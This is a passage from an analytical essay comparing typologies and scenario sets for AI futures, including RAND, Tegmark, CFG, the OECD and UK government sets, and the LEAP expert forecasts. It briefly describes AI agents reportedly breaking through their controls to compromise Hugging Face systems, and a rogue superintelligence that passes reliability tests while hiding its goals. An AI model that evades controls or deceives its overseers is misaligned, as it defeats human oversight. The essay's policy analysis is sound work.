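In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), also from RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues sort futures by how many actors develop AGI and who gains from it. They drew on 26 interviews and chose extreme cases over likely ones.

| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI is halted |
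|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Coalition of democracies leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The grid separates the number of developers from the number of powers that result. In the coalition scenario, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the United States and its allies restrict access to chips and pull ahead. Keeping development open to many countries therefore doesn't guarantee a balance of power.

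Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes affect each other and that the set isn't exhaustive. The columns also combine two questions, since "AGI is halted" concerns whether the technology exists and the others concern who benefits. No column covers a case in which America and China both gain on everybody else, and a country such as Brazil is hard to place anywhere in the table. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, avoids part of this problem by sorting its five scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development. Both are causes, so each scenario can have several outcomes.

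### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark starts from the ending. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises the twelve outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* for the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. Asking whether superintelligence exists, and who is in charge if it does, sorts most of them:

| Situation | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| People control a superintelligence | Enslaved god |
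| A superintelligence rules or restrains people | Benevolent dictator; protector god, which hides its influence; gatekeeper, which only prevents rival superintelligences; zookeeper |
| People and superintelligences live side by side | Libertarian utopia, based on property rights |
| AI replaces people | Conquerors, which get rid of them; descendants, which people regard as worthy heirs |
| No superintelligence is part of the outcome | Egalitarian utopia, without property; 1984, a human surveillance state; reversion to a pre-technological society; self-destruction by other means |

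No single criterion separates the twelve scenarios, because property, control, happiness and survival all enter at different points. The scenarios also overlap, since a protector god might well act as a gatekeeper. The most surprising omission is a world in which superintelligence proves too difficult to build and life goes on. There is also no clear place for a world of several rival states, each with its own obedient superintelligence.

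The philosopher Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, makes a different complaint. He thinks people discuss the singularity in false opposites, and he arranges Tegmark's outcomes in six pairs with a middle case for each:

| Opposed pair | Middle case |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia and egalitarian utopia | Private property with limits |
| Protector god and enslaved god | An AI that gives spiritual guidance |
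| Conquerors and descendants | An AI that wins people over through education and alliances |
| Benevolent dictator and self-destruction | People and AI govern together |
| Zookeeper and 1984 | Limited surveillance and protected data |
| Gatekeeper and reversion | An AI that welcomes competitors |

The pairs come from Harillo Pla, who marks the table as his own compilation, whereas Conn's summary gives a flat list. The first two pairs are real contrasts, but a benevolent dictator is hardly the opposite of humanity destroying itself before superintelligence arrives, and shared government isn't halfway between them. Harillo Pla contrasts 1984 with the zookeeper by reading both as ways an AI might treat people, but in Tegmark's 1984, humans run the surveillance to keep superintelligence from existing.

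His mixed scenario is a better criticism. A superintelligence might treat some people as zoo animals and others as respected ancestors, or run a libertarian society in one region and a dictatorship in another. He calls this "contextual intelligence" and thinks it would help the AI achieve its goals. The scenario can't combine all twelve outcomes, because some of them exclude superintelligence or people. But it does show that Tegmark's list assumes the whole world gets the same arrangement.

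### Five worlds and a question tree

The complaint about opposites fits another typology better. In 2023 the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, borrowed their format from a famous 1995 paper on five possible answers to the central questions of cryptography. Their worlds follow from asking whether AI runs out of steam, whether civilisation remains recognisable if it doesn't, and whether the result is good:

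- AI-Fizzle: AI disappoints, as nuclear power did.
- Futurama: AI remains a tool and does for people what the industrial revolution did, mostly for the better.
- AI-Dystopia: the technology is similar, but it brings surveillance and mass job losses, and rulers no longer need people who might refuse orders.
- Singularia: superintelligent AIs act like benevolent gods.
- Paperclipalypse: superintelligent AIs wipe people out, on purpose or as a side effect.

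Aaronson and Barak say that the worlds can mix and that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson replied that it probably belonged to one of three worlds, depending on whether one sees cyborg life as heaven, hell or neither. So the types overlap when people disagree about what is good.

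They also do poorly at separating cases that call for different action. In Futurama, regulation should prevent AI-Dystopia, chiefly by stopping a few companies or governments from monopolising AI, but someone who feared AI-Dystopia would do the same. Aaronson and Barak think regulation would be superfluous in Singularia and almost useless in Paperclipalypse, short of a worldwide shutdown enforced by armies. This treats the outcome as already fixed. A government that doesn't know which of the two it is heading for might be able to change the odds, and even the few years' delay that they concede ordinary regulation could bring could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer.

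The blogger Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, asks more questions and keeps them separate. His tree, published in November, has ten end states:

- If superintelligence arrives and follows an impersonal system of values, the result is the Singleton.
- If it follows its operators' intentions, the number of superintelligences decides between the World State (one), Power Concentration (a few) and MAD World (many).
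- If people fail to align it, the result is Classic Doom if that is fatal and Orion's Arm if the AI mostly leaves people alone.
- If it never arrives, the result is Permanent Underclass if lesser AI still automates almost all jobs, and Enduring Complementarity if it doesn't.
- Before any of this, people might use AI to cause a catastrophe (Misuse Doom) or ban superintelligence (Butlerian Jihad).

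The name MAD World alludes to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack and survive.

Each fork divides scenarios by a single criterion, which makes this the cleanest of the outcome typologies. Its gaps come from questions Borretti asks on only one branch. He asks how many superintelligences there are if they obey their operators, but not if they follow their own values, so the typology has no place for two AIs with different moral codes or ten unaligned ones fighting each other. The end states can also follow one another. Borretti says a ban might fail and return people to the start, and Misuse Doom could just as well happen in MAD World.

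The branching points in Borretti's scenarios will be more useful to a planner than the endings, because they include decisions someone will make, such as whether to build an AI that obeys its operator or one that follows a moral code. The outcome depends on the operator's character if the AI obeys, and otherwise on the code, which Borretti worries could drift over millions of years.

### Treaties, constitutions and goals

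With several powers, the problem is to stop them racing for a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice with illustrative payoffs, first as supporters of racing see it and then after allowing for the dangers of a race and the doubts about winning:

| What a country and its rival do | Payoff according to racers | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
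| Only the country races | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but it still never does worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 instead of 0. Even a slight suspicion that the rival will race therefore favours racing. If a treaty shares enough benefits to raise the value of mutual restraint to 4, holding back is better as long as the chance that the rival races is below a half. A treaty therefore needs both shared benefits and inspections good enough to keep each side's estimate of that chance below a half. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

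Some strategists would rely on threats instead, with each power ready to sabotage any rival's attempt at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this to slow progress without stopping it, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until building superintelligence no longer required a giant data centre. Inspectors who only count data centres would face the same problem. In a software explosion, they might also have very little time to notice cheating.

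A singleton has no rival to sign a treaty with, so limits on its power have to be internal and set in advance. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the first project to build AGI must decide what constitution to align it to. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board final say, including the power to change the constitution. If the AI then became superintelligent, the board could become an unelected world government. To prevent this, a legislature would have to decide before training began who could amend the constitution and which orders the AI must refuse, even from the board.

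In an ecosystem, people would need ways to live with machines nobody can switch off more than they would need a peace treaty between great powers or a single constitution. Hospitals and grid operators would want to be able to disconnect from a failing system and keep working, which they can practise now.

Outcome types mostly help people decide what to aim for. Nobody can draw up a preparedness plan for a protector god, but the people writing an AI's constitution have to decide whether the AI may deceive citizens for their own happiness. The distinction between conquerors and descendants also affects what people aim for. A reader of Aaronson and Barak's post wrote that he cared whether future beings had fulfilling lives, not whether they were human. Someone who agrees with him might accept being replaced by the right AI, while someone who disagrees would want to prevent it by almost any means,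 so the two could vote for different laws even if they agreed on every forecast.

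## How governments and companies build scenario sets

A ministry's staff may disagree about every forecast and still have to write one plan. Planners often deal with this by testing the plan against a scenario set, which is a handful of described futures. The oil company Shell was a pioneer of the practice in business, and governments and think tanks now build sets for AI. A set has to be small enough for busy people to use, so its makers leave out nearly all the futures they could have described. The three main methods differ in how they choose which futures to keep.

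### Two uncertainties, four scenarios

The simplest method fits on a whiteboard:

1. Choose a decision and a date, such as whom to hire between now and 2030.
2. List what could change the outcome, and pick the two items that matter most and are hardest to predict.
3. Describe two extremes for each.
4. Cross them in a grid, which gives four combinations.
5. Write a short story for each combination and ask how the plan would do in it.

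The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) builds four scenarios from two variables, the pace of AI progress and the development of workers' skills. In "Supercharged Progress", AI advances rapidly, the workforce is well prepared, and productivity soars. The other three scenarios combine fast AI progress with unprepared workers, slow progress with prepared workers, and slow progress with unprepared workers. A retailer could test a hiring plan against all four in an afternoon.

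The grid treats the two uncertainties as independent, but they may not be. If AI advances quickly and leaves less time for training, Supercharged Progress is harder to reach than its equal share of the grid implies.

The choice of axes also determines which futures planners consider. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), a Wharton School article for business leaders, begins with often conflicting signals from the previous six months. In one incident, AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A firm struck by that incident might choose security as an axis, while a rival more struck by what the same agents can do for productivity might choose adoption and never discuss a break-in.

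### Branching trees

A branching set starts with one story and splits it where an uncertain event could go either way. Borretti's tree of ten end states splits at questions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) splits its stories at dated events and gives each of the five core scenarios in *The future of AI* two endings.

In the scenario called Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose patience. Early in 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. If the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, cheap open models spread, and most people have time to adapt. The outcome is worse if the gamble works. A rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. By December hackers can use versions without safeguards, and ransomware overwhelms shops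 and local governments.

A tree like this shows planners when they would have to decide. A government that wanted to restrict downloadable models would need to act before the rival's release, because nobody can recall a model once copies are online.

The dates also make a scenario tree go out of date quickly. In the Plateau branch, progress levels off further by late 2026, but METR found Anthropic's models improving almost twice as fast as before. Progress has already diverged from this branch before the fork that leads to its two endings, so neither ending is much use on its original timetable. Progress could still stall later, and a planner could then reuse the fork with new dates.

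### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis handles more factors than a grid. Analysts list the possible values of each factor, form every combination, and remove those that contradict themselves. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used this method to imagine Earth in a thousand years, so that astronomers would better know which signs of technology to look for on other planets.

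One scenario set describes society by whether its economy has scarcity, who rules (one person, a few people, everybody or nobody), and whether its social structure is hierarchical or distributed. These three factors give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. Five more factors describe technology, including how it overlaps with the living world and whether anyone plans its development. They have 5, 4, 2, 3 and 3 values, which give 360 combinations, so the full set has 16 × 360 = 5,760 possible futures.

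The researchers scored pairs of values for consistency, from 0 for none to 3 for high, instead of reading all 5,760 possible futures. Rule by one person doesn't fit with a distributed society, for example, so that pair eliminates every future containing it. The scoring took 133 judgements, 20 for society and 113 for technology.

| Step | Futures left |
|---|---|
| Form every combination | 5,760 |
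| Strike out inconsistent pairs | 33 |
| Strike out societies and technologies that don't suit each other | 16 |
| Merge similar technologies | 10 |

The researchers had Claude draft arguments for and against each pair, then corrected its mistakes and made the decisions themselves.

The numerical scores make this method look more objective than it is. Haqq-Misra and colleagues kept pairs that scored 2 or 3 for society, but only those that scored 3 for technology. A looser rule could have left more futures. To get from 33 to 16, they asked whether the guiding myth of each society, such as "survival of the fittest", was compatible with that of each technology. Another team could easily answer that question differently. Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in later parts of their method.

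Their check left only three of the 16 societies, and the only one without scarcity is ruled by everybody and has a distributed structure. It removed any future in which a few people control machines that produce plenty for all. Wood and Chace both fear something close to that future, and neither considers it contradictory. An analyst may reject a combination as inconsistent when it is only unfamiliar.

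### From 512 combinations to ten endings

CFG used the same method before it wrote its stories. It began with 25 factors that could change major policy or investment decisions. It cut these to nine by leaving out factors that mostly act through others, such as a public backlash, and factors that mostly follow from others, such as job losses. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. This gave 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

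CFG describes four combinations that it struck out:

- Nobody has automated AI research, and nobody has found a way to align AI that works beyond human ability. CFG thought alignment mattered less in such a world.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of everybody, America has only a narrow lead over China, and there is no international agreement.
- Powerful models are free to download, and safeguards against misuse are inadequate.
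- America and China race for a decisive advantage without automated AI research.

These rules still leave 210 futures. The first and last rules together allow five of the eight combinations of their three factors, the second allows seven of eight, the third allows three of four, and the ninth factor can take either value, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. Most of the reduction from 210 to ten came from grouping similar futures and choosing the groups that seemed most useful to policymakers.

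Read literally, CFG's second rule removes every future in which China is clearly ahead and there is no agreement. CFG defines a narrow lead as an American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, although its explanation of the rule mistakenly gives the reverse. No American developer can have a narrow lead and also be at least a year ahead of everyone else. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone else, the American "lead" is negative, so it counts as narrow.

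The third rule doesn't match its explanation either. CFG says it left out powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, but the combination it lists has inadequate safeguards, which make misuse more likely. The last rule is a judgement about politics. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons, which can't improve themselves, so they might well race to build AI that can't improve itself.

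Because CFG published its rules, outsiders can find these mistakes and restore the missing futures. CFG also showed drafts to 20 outside experts, none of them from industry. The experts persuaded CFG that an arms race might lead to a long standoff instead of war, so the arms race scenario now has both endings.

### Four sets compared

Three other institutions have built sets that also run to about 2030:

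- The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report the results. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials and AI researchers.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, after interviews with experts and a study of past trends.
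- The British government's science office published the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in June. It replaces a set from 2023, for which more than 70 experts helped cut 32 combinations to 13 and then voted for five.

| Set | Made for | What varies | Slowest future | Fastest future | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Policymakers, especially European ones | Speed and concentration of AI development, with seven or so further factors behind them | A new AI winter | Intelligence explosion | Test policies against every scenario; build resilience |
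| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | National security officials | Ability, controllability, number of leading developers | AI barely better than in 2026 | Superintelligence, in three of five scenarios | Prepare now for the hardest cases; cooperate internationally |
| Hobbs and colleagues | OECD governments | AI ability only | AI roughly as able as in 2025 | AI that matches or surpasses people, with superintelligence as a variant | Consider all four trajectories |
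| Government Office for Science | British government departments | Six uncertainties | Progress slows after 2028, but AI writes nearly all code | AI that improves itself and beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Use the set to test and adapt each department's policies |

All four reach at least the edge of an intelligence explosion. Korinek and colleagues' three economic scenarios stop short of one, so a finance ministry that used only them could prepare for high unemployment but would have no reason to discuss losing control of AI.

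The scenario sets differ more in their slowest scenarios than in their fastest. The OECD paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and treats a stall at about the level AI had reached by then as plausible. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely and include it mainly to mark the limit of what could happen. The British set has no stall, and even its lowest score for ability means AI "substantially more capable" than in 2026. Leaving out a stall looks like the better choice after a year of rapid progress.

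None of the four sets gives probabilities for its scenarios. Several institutions included very fast progress, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Cass-Beggs, da Mota, Hobbs and Docherty all advised CFG on its scenarios, and the British and OECD teams both used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The British team reports that the length of software task AI completes about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. If that measure exaggerates progress on real work, as Naam argues, both sets share the error.

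### Several dangers in one scenario

The British office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on its six uncertainties. A high score for security means AI is safe and hard to misuse, and a high score for access means many companies and countries have leading AI.

| Scenario | Ability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
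| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The fastest AI progress appears only in Take-Off, the scenario that also has the worst security, the most job displacement and the least cooperation. If a plan to use AI in hospitals fails in that scenario, the health department can't tell whether it fails because AI is so capable, because AI is secretly pursuing its own goals, or because an arms race has made everybody careless, and each cause would need a different fix.

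A small set of scenarios can't isolate the effect of every score, since six scores from 1 to 5 allow 15,625 combinations. But a department whose plan fails in Take-Off can rewrite the scenario with one score changed, such as security raised from 1 to 5, and see whether the plan then works. Cass-Beggs and da Mota allow a similar comparison by including both superintelligence that people control and superintelligence that they don't.

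### Tracing one recommendation

Cass-Beggs and da Mota started with five levels of AI ability, two levels of controllability and three options for the number of leading developers, which makes 30 combinations. They chose among these mainly for their usefulness. They dropped the level at which AI roughly equals people, because they expect superintelligence to follow almost at once. They kept controllable superintelligence, despite thinking it highly unlikely, because some companies are counting on it.

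Their five scenarios are AI Stall; Precarious Precipice, in which AI is very capable but not yet at human level in everything; Hypercompetition, with several controlled superintelligences; Hyperpower, with only one; and Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence), with at least one superintelligence that nobody controls. They sort their advice into "no regrets" measures, which should help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter most in one.

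One "no regrets" measure is to encourage widespread adoption of reliable AI while keeping unreliable AI out of critical systems. It comes most directly from the AI Stall scenario, in which models stop improving and a country gets richer mainly by using the existing ones well. A government can speed this up by training workers and widening access to computing power.

In Precarious Precipice, the advice to adopt AI needs a limit. A country that adopts too little falls behind its rivals, but one that adopts too much may suffer large accidents or gradually lose human control of its institutions. No country could safely limit adoption alone, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that countries might agree on a ceiling. A minister who had spent four years promoting adoption might find that ceiling hard to defend.

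National adoption policy matters much less in Hypercompetition and Hyperpower. Whoever controls a superintelligence has effectively unlimited power over everybody else and decides who shares in the gains. Familiarity with ordinary AI tools wouldn't give a country much say in that decision.

In the Rogue ASI scenario, widespread adoption of AI could be disastrous. The emergency plan includes destroying data centres and, if necessary, shutting down the internet and much of the world's computing for a long time. The more hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on AI, the more people a shutdown would hurt, and the longer leaders would hesitate to order one. Requiring the AI to be reliable offers little protection, because a rogue superintelligence would probably pass every reliability test a ministry could set and may behave perfectly until it no longer needs people.

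The measure is good in one future, needs a limit in the second, hardly matters in the next two and could be fatal in the last, so "no regrets" is the wrong label for it. A stricter version that promoted AI only where essential services could still run without it would do better in Rogue ASI but would mean slower growth in AI Stall.

Another recommendation doesn't fit every version of its scenario. For Hypercompetition, Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise governments to bring AI companies under democratic state control before those companies can take over the government. This makes sense in their first version, where five companies each have a superintelligence. In their second version, the American and Chinese governments have already taken control, and the danger is a catastrophic war between them. In Hyperpower, state control could give one government both the only superintelligence and the army,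 and Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that even well-established democracies have strong enough safeguards for that. They consider international control instead, with rival military powers watching one another.

They conclude that governments may need to start on the necessary bets as well as the "no regrets" measures, because so much is at stake. This approach is reasonable for research, monitoring and emergency planning. It can't settle whether to nationalise a company, because a government can't nationalise a company and also leave it alone.

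### Whether the exercises improve decisions

The British office reports that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. This demand is weak evidence that the scenarios help, since officials might enjoy a scenario workshop without changing their plans.

Experiments published in 1993 by the management researcher Paul Schoemaker provide some better evidence. He studied confidence ranges, such as a low and a high figure between which someone is 90% sure that next year's sales will fall. People usually make these ranges too narrow, and he found that thinking through several scenarios tended to widen them. But scenarios too extreme for people to believe could leave them more confident in their original view. Presenting Rogue ASI to sceptical officials could have this effect.

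Widening a forecast range doesn't always improve it. A minister who expected automated AI research between 2029 and 2032 before a workshop, and between 2027 and 2045 after it, has become less confident but not necessarily more accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to collect many such ranges and count how often the actual date fell within them. Someone who answered every question with "between now and 2200" would score well on that count, but the answers wouldn't help a planner.

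In an experiment published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found a different benefit. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. For example, a manager may approve a plan described as saving 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan described as losing 400. This matters for AI policy because lobbyists can describe the same six-month delay as added safety or lost growth. But people who resist misleading wording can still be wrong about the future.

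Studies of company performance come closer to what planners care about, but they are harder to interpret. In 2001, John Phelps and colleagues studied British water supply and IT consulting firms and found some signs that those using scenarios did better, though the results were mixed. The firms had chosen whether to use scenarios, and a well-run company may be more likely both to hold planning exercises and to make money, even if the exercises contribute nothing.

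This evidence concerns people who face familiar uncertainties, such as sales, prices and competitors. An intelligence explosion would differ in two ways that no laboratory study can correct for. It would affect every country at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. It would also happen only once, and one outcome can't show whether a planner's 90% ranges were well calibrated, because even well-calibrated ranges miss one time in ten.

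Researchers could still test part of the process. They could give a scenario set to a random half of a government's crisis teams, then put all the teams through the same simulated AI emergency and measure how quickly each noticed the danger and what it forgot. The result would show whether the set helped officials respond to an emergency that someone had already imagined.

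## Putting probabilities on scenario types

The four institutional scenario sets for 2030 give no probabilities, but a ministry with a single budget has to decide how much to spend preparing for each future. One way to get rough odds is to describe the futures to experts and ask how likely each one is. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has tried something similar. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly answers questions about AI. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

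### Three scenarios for 2030

In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios in a separate survey. They cover five areas of ability, and these are some of the details:

| | Research | Freelance software jobs | Novels | Household robots |
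|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI reviews literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | Need heavy human rewriting | Unload dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid improvements, but no revolutions | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | Good enough for a mainstream publisher, with normal editing | Unload dishwashers in any American home, as fast as most people |
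| Rapid | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months | AI outperforms every human freelancer | Could win a Pulitzer Prize | Wash up anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing too |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anybody uses it. A task counts only if AI can do it about as cheaply and reliably as a professional.

The average expert's answers in the first wave were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Later surveys gave these figures:

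| Survey | Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, mid-2025 (averages) | Experts | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| LEAP, February 2026 (medians) | Experts | 24% | 50% | 20% |
| Karger and colleagues, October 2025 to February 2026 (averages) | Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Same survey | AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Same survey | Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |

The LEAP rows show no clear movement towards rapid progress, although comparing an average with a median is only a loose check. Karger and colleagues got lower figures for rapid progress, even though they showed their respondents LEAP's early results. Differences in the mix of professions don't explain the lower figures, because the median economist answered 20% in LEAP and 10% in their survey.

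By spring 2026, forecasts of AI's effect had risen slightly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists again rated the effect they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

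### What the 23% measures

LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The institute announced the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although LEAP had not asked how likely that was.

A share of votes is different from a probability. Someone might expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 95% sure that she will win. Three imaginary panelists show how little the answers reveal:

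| What the panelist believes | How the panelist answers | Answer for "rapid" | Panelist's probability that most of the panel will choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress will certainly be patchy, and 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" | Gives that share | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 20% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case 90% will choose "rapid"; otherwise 6% will | Averages the two cases | 23% | 20% |
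| The same | Gives the most likely share | 6% | 20% |

Readers pointed this out in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and one wrote that he knew of no way to derive probabilities from the question. A researcher on the project defended the design, explaining that "rapid progress" has no official definition to check in 2030. A vote of the panel will produce a definite number, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward the accurate ones. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but the answers still aren't probabilities.

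The institute changed its wording in December 2025, after the blogger titotal helped make the case for doing so. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panelists "will say the world most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. The correction makes the report accurate, but the panelists were never asked how probable each scenario is. A planner who uses 23% as the chance of rapid progress could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

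Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed great progress. Panelists could choose only among three futures, and in the slowest, AI did half of all day-long freelance software jobs and made songs as good as a major label's. One critic called this nearly AGI. The researcher replied that "best match" also covers anything slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that a longer list would tire respondents and make their answers worse. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

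A year later, the complaint looks weak for intellectual work. In the slow scenario, AI solves hard problems only rarely, but mathematicians and AI together proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The complaint looks stronger for robots, because when the critics were writing, forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a robot that could do various household chores until mid-2032.

In each of LEAP's three scenarios, AI progresses at the same pace in all five areas. But five areas with three levels each allow 3⁵ = 243 combinations. AI might match the rapid scenario in mathematics and the slow one in kitchen work, and panelists would then have to decide which matters more.

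### How the list changes the answer

A list of three futures can also influence the odds people give. In five studies published in 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that judged probabilities depend on how the questioner divides up the possibilities, an effect they call partition dependence. If one form asks about a single broad range of values and another splits that range in two, people tend to give the two halves a higher combined probability than the whole.

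Fox and Clemen think this bias arises because people start by giving every listed option an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities, showed it.

A simple formula describes the effect:

answer = (1 − w)p + w/n

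Here p is the person's considered belief, n is the number of options and w is the weight given to an even split. Suppose someone believes, after careful thought, that the chance of rapid progress is 10%:

| Number of options | Even split | Answer if w is a half | Answer if w is a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 22% | 16% |
| 6 | 17% | 13% | 12% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

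If panel members believed the probability was about 10% but gave half the weight to an even split among three options, they would answer about 22%, close to LEAP's 23%. Listing three options could therefore have produced much of the figure. We can't conclude that the panel's considered belief was about 10%, though, because nobody has measured how much weight its members gave to an even split.

The number of scenarios a typology gives to fast AI progress matters as much as the total number of scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's five national security scenarios include three with superintelligence. An official who thinks superhuman AI is 10% likely, and averages that estimate with an even split across the scenarios, would give those three a total of 35%. In the British government's set of five, only Take-Off has AI that beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the same official would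 give it 15%. The two sets could therefore lead to very different budgets even though the official's view of AI is the same.

LEAP's forecasts are hard to reconcile, and partition dependence might explain why. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that, if this happened, it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20%. But the median expert also gave 20% to the rapid scenario, which describes AI roughly as capable, along with excellent robots, by the end of 2030. The rapid scenario was one of three options, which may have drawn answers toward a third each, while experts answered the AGI question with a probability and a date, without a list of scenarios. The scenario question's looser standard could also explain the mismatch, since AI well short of the rapid description might still match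 it better than the other two.

The wording of a question can matter even more than the list of scenarios. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, the median date by which AI would outperform people at every task was 2047. When they asked the similar-sounding question of when AI could automate every occupation, the median was 2116. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people asked for a percentage gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5%. People asked for odds of "1 in X", with examples such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

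### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely, because they all have to come true, but often makes it easier to believe. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction error. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would also break off relations. An invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone, but the forecasters gave the combination more than three times the probability, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

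AI scenarios contain many such reasons. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop called AI Pathways, where one group imagined how the world might come to pause AI development. In its scenario, OpenAI releases GPT-5 in mid-2025. The next year, terrorists use a similar model to blackmail politicians in several countries, Interpol finds out, and the scandal leads governments to act. The United States proposes a treaty banning the largest training runs, and China signs because it wants access to chips. If each of five steps had a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole scenario would have about a 17% chance.

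The story was right that GPT-5 would come out in 2025. But it also has China unable to match GPT-4 by the time of the pause, and Chinese companies passed that level long ago, so the story is already wrong. Because governments could still agree to a pause for other reasons, a planner should assign the probability to the treaty and treat the blackmail plot as an illustration.

Working through several scenarios can inflate the probabilities people assign to them. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes experiments in which specialists considered many possible futures for Canada and Japan. As they imagined how each future could come about, they gave it a higher probability, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and were generally better forecasters, were more susceptible to this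 effect.

Scaling the probabilities down to total 100% doesn't correct the distortion. Suppose an official starts with 45% for slow progress, 45% for moderate and 10% for rapid, and finishes a workshop at 50%, 50% and 40%. Dividing each by the total of 140% leaves 29% for rapid progress, nearly three times the original figure, even if the official has only learned how to picture it. The original 10% isn't necessarily better, because a workshop can widen forecasts that were too narrow, but the organisers should record it before the stories begin.

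### Asking what follows if

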